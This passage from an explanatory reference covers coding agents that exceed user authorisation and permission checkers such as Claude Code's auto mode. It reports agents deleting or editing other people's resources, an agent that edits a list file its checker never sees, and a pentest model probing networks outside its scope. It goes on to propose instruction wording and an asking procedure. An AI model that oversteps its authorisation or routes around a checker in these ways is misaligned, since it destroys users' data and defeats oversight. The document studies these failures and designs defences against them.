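The study is most relevant to the prediction that a rule based on which tool the agent uses will miss destruction done by editing. In artifact cleanup, auto mode let through 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, or 92.9 per cent, and 49 of the 78 were file edits. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it opened objects.json, a file that listed the stored items, and changed the list. Auto mode was bound to allow those edits, since file edits skip the checker by design. It is more informative that the agent took this route so often, although nobody had told it to avoid the checker.

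In the test, objects.json stood in for a real storage service. Elsewhere, removing a line from a list might leave the stored file untouched, so editing a list deletes something only if the list controls what exists. Ji and colleagues give the example of settings files that determine which servers a company runs. They doubt that Anthropic's reason for the exemption, that users can review edits later, holds for such files, because an automated session may apply the change before anyone looks.

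The exemption for edits accounts for only a minority of the misses. If the checker had also judged edits, and had missed them at the same rate as other actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81 to about 70 per cent. In artifact cleanup, the checker let through 29 of the 35 unauthorised actions that reached it. Branch cleanup used only Git commands, all of which reached the checker, and it missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

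The human reviewer and the model disagreed about six actions in the sample. Three of the disagreements were about edits to items the user had authorised, and whether it matters that the agent edited a file instead of using the proper command. This is hard to settle because, on Goldman's theory, editing a list and running a cancellation command are different acts even if both cancel the same job, and a user who asked for the job to be cancelled may not have agreed to both methods.

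The study gives little support to the prediction that a rule based on the tool used would block harmless deletions. Of the 22 false blocks, 13 were service restarts and 6 were job cancellations, so only 3 came from the tasks about deleting branches or stored files. The checker is also a model that evaluates each request, not a list of forbidden commands. It seems to have reacted to signs of danger, since it blocked 16 of 46 authorised actions on production or shared systems and 6 of 65 elsewhere. However, it missed 56 of 75 unauthorised actions on production or shared systems.

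Ji and colleagues also suspect that the checker treats commands with many targets as riskier. The share of unauthorised actions it missed fell from 94.4 per cent when the request named one target to 77.6 per cent when the request was broadest. This is weak evidence because the mix of tasks differed and the confidence intervals (83.3 to 100 and 65.6 to 88.9) overlap, although Ji and colleagues say they don't.

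Rules based on purpose are harder to assess from these results. Most of the unauthorised actions helped with the cleanup the user had requested, so a gate based on purpose would have allowed them, as auto mode usually did. But the checker may have allowed them for other reasons, and only a test like the one proposed for drafts could rule those out.

There is better evidence for the prediction that a rule based on effect fails where the state is unknown. The checker received the agent's commands but not their results, and a command to cancel a job may not show who owns it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later added the permitted scope to the same requests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. With the scope added, checkers missed 60 per cent of unauthorised job cancellations when they did not receive the commands' results and 4 per cent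 when they did. Tests of Caper, which runs a command before judging it, suggest the same for hidden file losses.

None of the study's four kinds of task involved a move, so it didn't test the predictions about step 5. Wu and colleagues note that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working directory skip the checker, so a move within one project folder might not reach it. The six cases in the table of predictions would make a simple test, because each rule gets a different set of them wrong. The study also can't show whether an agent that has to wait for approval would regard an edit as an action, because its branch requests told the agent to "act directly instead of asking a follow-up" if it had enough information.

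## How to write and apply an instruction that settles the matter

In the tests of Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous requests, the agent often changed things that belonged to someone else. Some of the requests hadn't ruled that out, so a careful person could have made the same mistake. Users can prevent some of these errors by stating what they are authorising, and three studies from 2026 measured how much difference the wording makes.

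### What stating the scope changes

Yang and colleagues gave the 128 requests from those tests to three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and let each product's own permission checker judge the agent's actions. The agents attempted 143 unauthorised actions, and the checkers let through 54 per cent of them in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. None of the checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

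The main problem was missing information, since 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. For example, under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention owners. A checker could find out who owned a file, but couldn't tell whether ownership mattered to the user.

The researchers then added a scope statement to each request. A typical one allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain user and a certain component. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without the statement:

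| Checker | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67 per cent differs from the earlier 54 because a checker doesn't always give the same verdict twice.)

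Stronger checker models did not substitute for the statement. With a stronger model, Codex missed 82 of its 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

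The agents also behaved better with the scope stated. In the original runs, 91 of the 128 tasks ended with unauthorised changes. The agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, and in those 384 runs they attempted no action that the answer key ruled out.

These results are for users who state every relevant limit. The researchers took the statements from the answer key, which a real user doesn't have, and didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

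Users who can't specify everything should specify the target first. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues varied the clarity of the operation and of its target separately across 2,208 prompts. Among runs in which an agent acted, the share that did exactly what the user intended fell from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent as the operation became vaguer. It fell much further as the target became vaguer. An agent can often work out what a vague verb means if the object is clearly named, but if several objects fit the description, it has to guess or ask.

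The study's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, depending on the agent and model, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Agents often did nothing, so the share of all runs was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

Naming the target also helps less when the agent changes a shared setting. A setting that directs web traffic, for instance, can affect services the user never mentioned. Agents went beyond the authorised scope in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2 per cent of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, but in no more than 37.6 per cent of runs on any other kind of task.

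The third study removed a statement instead of adding one. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, wrote 76 harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a section on what the user had consented to. Without that section, the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller in a set of 500 tasks that also varied in other ways, where GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4 per cent of tasks with no stated limits and 11.8 per cent of those with explicit ones.

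Qu and colleagues define an overreaching, or "overeager", step formally:

Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read ∩ R ≠ ∅)

Here op is the step, and A is the set of actions the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. ΔΣ_write is what the step changes, ΔΣ_read is what it reads, and R is a list of sensitive places, such as files that hold passwords. So a step overreaches if the user hasn't authorised it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive, whether or not it does any harm.

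The formula doesn't specify how to describe a step when deciding whether it belongs to A. If the user approved moving contract.pdf and the move overwrites last year's contract, the move belongs to A but the overwriting doesn't, even though one call does both.

### When the words run out

Qu and colleagues worry that an agent with a stated scope will start "pattern-matching declaration text" instead of working out the limits for itself. That is a problem for them because they were building a test of judgement, but it matters less to a user who only wants the right files deleted. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent with better judgement still could not have worked out most of the missing rules, though it might have asked about them.

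The worry is stronger when the text doesn't mention a case, or when the agent ignores the text. In one of Qu and colleagues' runs, an agent deleted a file marked "do not delete", even though the request specified what was off limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people using language models to test networks for security holes, describes similar lapses. One participant asked a model to test two authorised parts of a network, and the model found a third and tested that too. In another session, the model suggested a network outside the authorised scope, the participant chose it from the options, and the model treated the choice as authorisation. It carried on even after recognising that the original scope didn't include that network. Whether the participant really consented depends on whether they knew the network was out of scope, which the model could have told them.

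The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to expect gaps in any list of rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce it but can't remove it, because they use general words too.

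Hart thought the trouble had a more basic cause than language. People can't foresee every combination of facts, and they may not have decided what they want until a case comes up. Someone who bans vehicles for the sake of quiet may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Similarly, a user who has never lost an unread mark may have no view on whether an agent may clear one.

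Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer replies that the example is troubling only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. Nobody would wonder whether a rule against vehicles forbids a memorial bed of poppies, so the words must have some meaning before anyone looks for a purpose.

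An instruction's purpose is still a useful guide for an agent, but using it to extend a ban is safer than using it to extend a permission. If the agent at PocketOS had mistakenly applied the rule against destructive Git commands to a web request, its user would only have had to answer a question. The user may lose a contract if an agent takes "file the contract" to permit whatever filing involves.

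Hart still thought rules worked well where an easily recognised event mattered so much that the circumstances seldom changed people's view of it. His main example was killing. Losing the only copy of a document is fairly close to such an event, but clearing an unread mark isn't. He noted that legal systems leave part of the decision on less predictable matters until the case arises and somebody can make an informed choice, which for an agent means asking the user.

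*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried two other remedies from law for ambiguous rules. It gave language models principles for interpreting the rules, and it repeatedly rewrote the rules themselves. Both showed some promise in reducing ambiguity.

An agent can also learn the user's limits from experience. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that adjusts how often it asks according to what the user has approved and refused. In a small test with 11 proposed changes and an invented cautious user, it asked about all four changes that a judging model had marked as needing approval, plus two others. Claude Code, given the same user's preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. But an agent that learns from approvals may treat one approval as a pattern, the error that Anthropic found in its own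 checker. And if users approve nearly every prompt out of habit, the agent will learn that nearly everything is acceptable to them.

### An instruction that names results

For the contract folder, the user could replace "don't act until I say so" with something like this:

> You may read the contract folder and my mail about it, and write in your own notes. Get my approval before you change or delete anything else, or put anything where other people can see it. When you ask, tell me what would be lost and who would be affected.

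This instruction avoids the word "act". It allows reading and planning but forbids saving a draft in the shared mailbox. "Anything else" gives the agent a default for cases the user hasn't thought of. Taken literally, it also forbids clearing unread marks, so a user who doesn't care about them should say so.

When the user later approves an action, the approval should name the target and what must be kept, for example "Move contract.pdf into the 'signed' folder in the archive, and keep every file already there." Since compaction can remove instructions from the agent's context, these limits should also go in a standing instruction file, or in the approval gate if it can enforce them.

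### A procedure for the agent

No instruction covers every case, so the agent or its harness also needs a way to apply the instruction to a particular call. The following procedure is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though some of the experiments support parts of it.

1. List what the call will do, given the present state of the files and mail.
2. Mark each result outside the agent's own workspace, including anything another person or program could see or use.
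3. Compare each marked result, described as a result, with the user's words. They may permit it, forbid it or not mention it.
4. If the state is unknown, look, or rehearse the call somewhere safe, and then correct the list.
5. Hold the call if the user's words forbid a result. Ask if they don't mention a result and restoring what it changed would be difficult.
6. Name that result in the question.

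In step 5 of the contract-folder example, the agent has to look in the archive folder before it can complete the list. It then has to compare "replaces last year's signed contract" with what the user said. If it compared only "moves contract.pdf", it would be relying again on the bad argument that approving the move means approving the loss.

Looking first usually makes sense because it requires nothing from the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty for asking. In one worked example, the agent asks at once if the penalty is low, but only after six failed searches if it is very high.

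However, an imperfect check is worthwhile only when the stakes are in a middle range, according to a calculation in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026). If little is at stake, the agent would go ahead whatever the check showed. If the stakes are high enough, no result from an unreliable check would justify going ahead, so the agent shouldn't spend time on it. A folder listing is reliable enough to be useful in most cases, but a week-old note about the folder may not be.

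The agent may also find several readings of the user's words when it compares a result with them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, and says the agent should present the choices instead of silently picking one. But if one action suits every reading, the agent doesn't need to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the test for going ahead, and found that models often stop when they already have a justified action. For example, if the user has approved filing the contract in the archive but hasn't specified a file name, the agent can save it as contract-2026.pdf and leave the old file alone.

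The most doubtful part of the procedure is its exemption for results that are easy to restore. The exemption would be too generous to the agent if "easy" meant only "possible", so it should apply only if the agent can undo the result completely in a call or two, from something it has confirmed exists, before anyone relies on the change. But Yang and colleagues found a checker misusing a similar idea. With the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 30 unauthorised actions as medium-risk and poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, mentioning in 15 of those cases that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

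An unauthorised step can also be wrong without doing damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has deleted some promotional emails. She lost nothing important, but the agent made a decision she had kept for herself. In their 6,864 test runs, agents exceeded their authorisation 19.2 per cent of the time, and more than a third of those cases came from tasks where this caused no direct harm. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation may ask but may not act outside its own system.

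For these reasons, the exemption covers only results the user doesn't mention, and never anything the user forbids. The agent should also report each time it uses the exemption. A user who wants the stricter rule can get it by forbidding "anything else", as the sample instruction does, because that phrase covers every result the user doesn't name.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with a digital fingerprint of the exact item the person reviewed, to catch changes between the approval and the call. A separate program, which alone holds the credentials for the irreversible step, compares the fingerprint with the current item and stops if they differ. The paper tests the design on records of past work, not in live use. For step 5, the fingerprint would have to cover the archive folder as well as contract.pdf, since a colleague could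 save another file there after the user approves.

### What each theory of acts would change

A coarse-grained theorist would treat the list as descriptions of one act, rely on the second stage to shorten it, and add a stage, which Fine would not need, to record which description the user approved.

For Goldman, the list is an act tree, and the agent can tell from its links which circumstances to check. Goldman would also include acts that only add detail, such as moving the file on a weekday, but the agent could drop those because they produce no further result.

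A component theorist would want the agent to follow each result to its end, so the list for trashing the messages would include their deletion 30 days later. Bennett's theory gives the same list.

Beardsley's theory would require the largest correction. He counts a further act only where there is a further effect, so an agent that used his theory to list its distinct acts would leave out breaking the firm's retention rule. If office convention treats putting a draft in the shared folder as clearing it for sending, the agent would leave out that clearance too. It would have to list rules and conventions separately.

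Maher would begin with permission and ask which results change what people may do or expect of one another, which is a useful way to shorten the list. For example, clearing an unread mark changes what colleagues will do in an office where the mark means that a message still needs an answer, but elsewhere it may change nothing that anyone relies on.

### The seven steps

The table shows the results of applying the procedure under the user's original instruction to go through the folder and mail, suggest what to tidy, and not act until told. In the table, "don't act" means at least "don't carry out the tidying".

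| Step | Result to check | User's words | Easy to restore? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open an unread message | The unread mark disappears | Allow reading; don't mention the mark | Yes | Read it without clearing the mark, or put the mark back |
| 2. Write a plan in its notes | None outside its workspace | Allow it | – | Go ahead |
| 3. Save a draft in the shared mailbox | The colleague can read it and send it | Don't mention it | Not once it is sent | Keep the text in its notes, or ask |
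| 4. Create a "signed" folder | A new, empty folder appears | Forbid it for now | Yes | Hold it and suggest it |
| 5. Move contract.pdf | The file changes place and replaces last year's contract | Forbid the move for now; don't mention the loss | No, unless there is a backup | List the archive folder, then suggest the move under a new file name |
| 6. Trash three messages | They leave the mailbox now and disappear in 30 days | Forbid it for now | Only until the trash empties | Hold it, and give the deletion date in the suggestion |
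| 7. Delete a duplicate | One copy is permanently lost | Forbid it for now | Yes, if an identical copy survives | Hold it, and name the surviving copy in the suggestion |

The user asked for suggestions, so the agent can put steps 4 to 7 in one list, with their results, instead of interrupting four times. It should also check the list as a whole, and compare the duplicates again just before deleting one, because steps 5 and 7 together could leave no copy.

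Suppose the user then approves only "file the signed contract in the archive". That covers moving the contract but not overwriting the old file or doing the rest of the tidying, so the agent should give the contract a new name. If the old file has to be replaced, the agent could ask, "The archive already contains last year's signed contract under this name, and I can't find another copy. Should I replace it?"

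### When a question is worth the interruption

Agents that consult the user seem to exceed their authorisation less often. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded it in 14.0 per cent of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the runs where they didn't. The researchers didn't control which agents asked, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The user was also a program that always refused unauthorised proposals, and real users don't always refuse them.

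Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost to the user. Published error rates make it possible to try this on an example. Suppose a permission checker has allowed a step, and the harness could still ask the user about it. The chance that the step is unauthorised is

r = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

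where p is the share of all steps that are unauthorised, m is the checker's miss rate and f is its false-block rate. If an unauthorised step would cost the user L minutes and a question takes q minutes, the question is worth asking when r × L is greater than q.

This example assumes that 10 steps in 100 are unauthorised, that each unauthorised step would take 30 minutes to put right, and that each question takes 30 seconds to answer. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took a median of 33 seconds over prompts that stated the combined consequence. The error rates come from Yang and colleagues' repeated test of Claude Code's checker.

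| Per 100 steps | Scope not stated | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 67% | 8% |
| False-block rate | 42% | 2% |
| Unauthorised steps allowed | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Authorised steps allowed | 52.2 | 88.2 |
| Chance that an allowed step is unauthorised | 11.4% | 0.9% |
| Expected loss per allowed step | 3 min 25 s | 16 s |
| Worth a 30-second question? | Yes | No |

Without a stated scope, the checker's approval is not evidence that a step is authorised. A step it allowed is slightly more likely to be unauthorised than a step chosen at random, because the checker blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. There were only 24 unauthorised actions, so that difference may be due to chance. When the scope is stated, the checker's approval is informative enough that asking the user would usually waste their time.

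Even when the user has stated the scope, the agent's question is worth asking if a mistake would take more than about 56 minutes to fix, as losing the only signed copy of a contract probably would. This threshold assumes that the user always notices the problem when asked. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best prompt. If users miss problems at that rate, the threshold rises to about 73 minutes.

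Whether the question is worth asking also depends on how common unauthorised steps are. If 1 step in 100 were unauthorised, the expected loss without a stated scope would fall from 3 minutes 25 seconds to about 21 seconds, and the question would no longer be worth asking about an ordinary step.

The time a user loses to a question is the hardest figure to estimate. Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes two seconds of a programmer's time, which would make asking worthwhile in both columns, but it would be worthwhile in neither if the interruption broke the programmer's concentration for five minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore measures how demanding and how justified each question is, as well as how many there are. Timing probably matters too. Of the 21 experienced programmers in Shukla and colleagues' survey, 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones,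 when a user is more likely to be ready to read a list of what would be lost.
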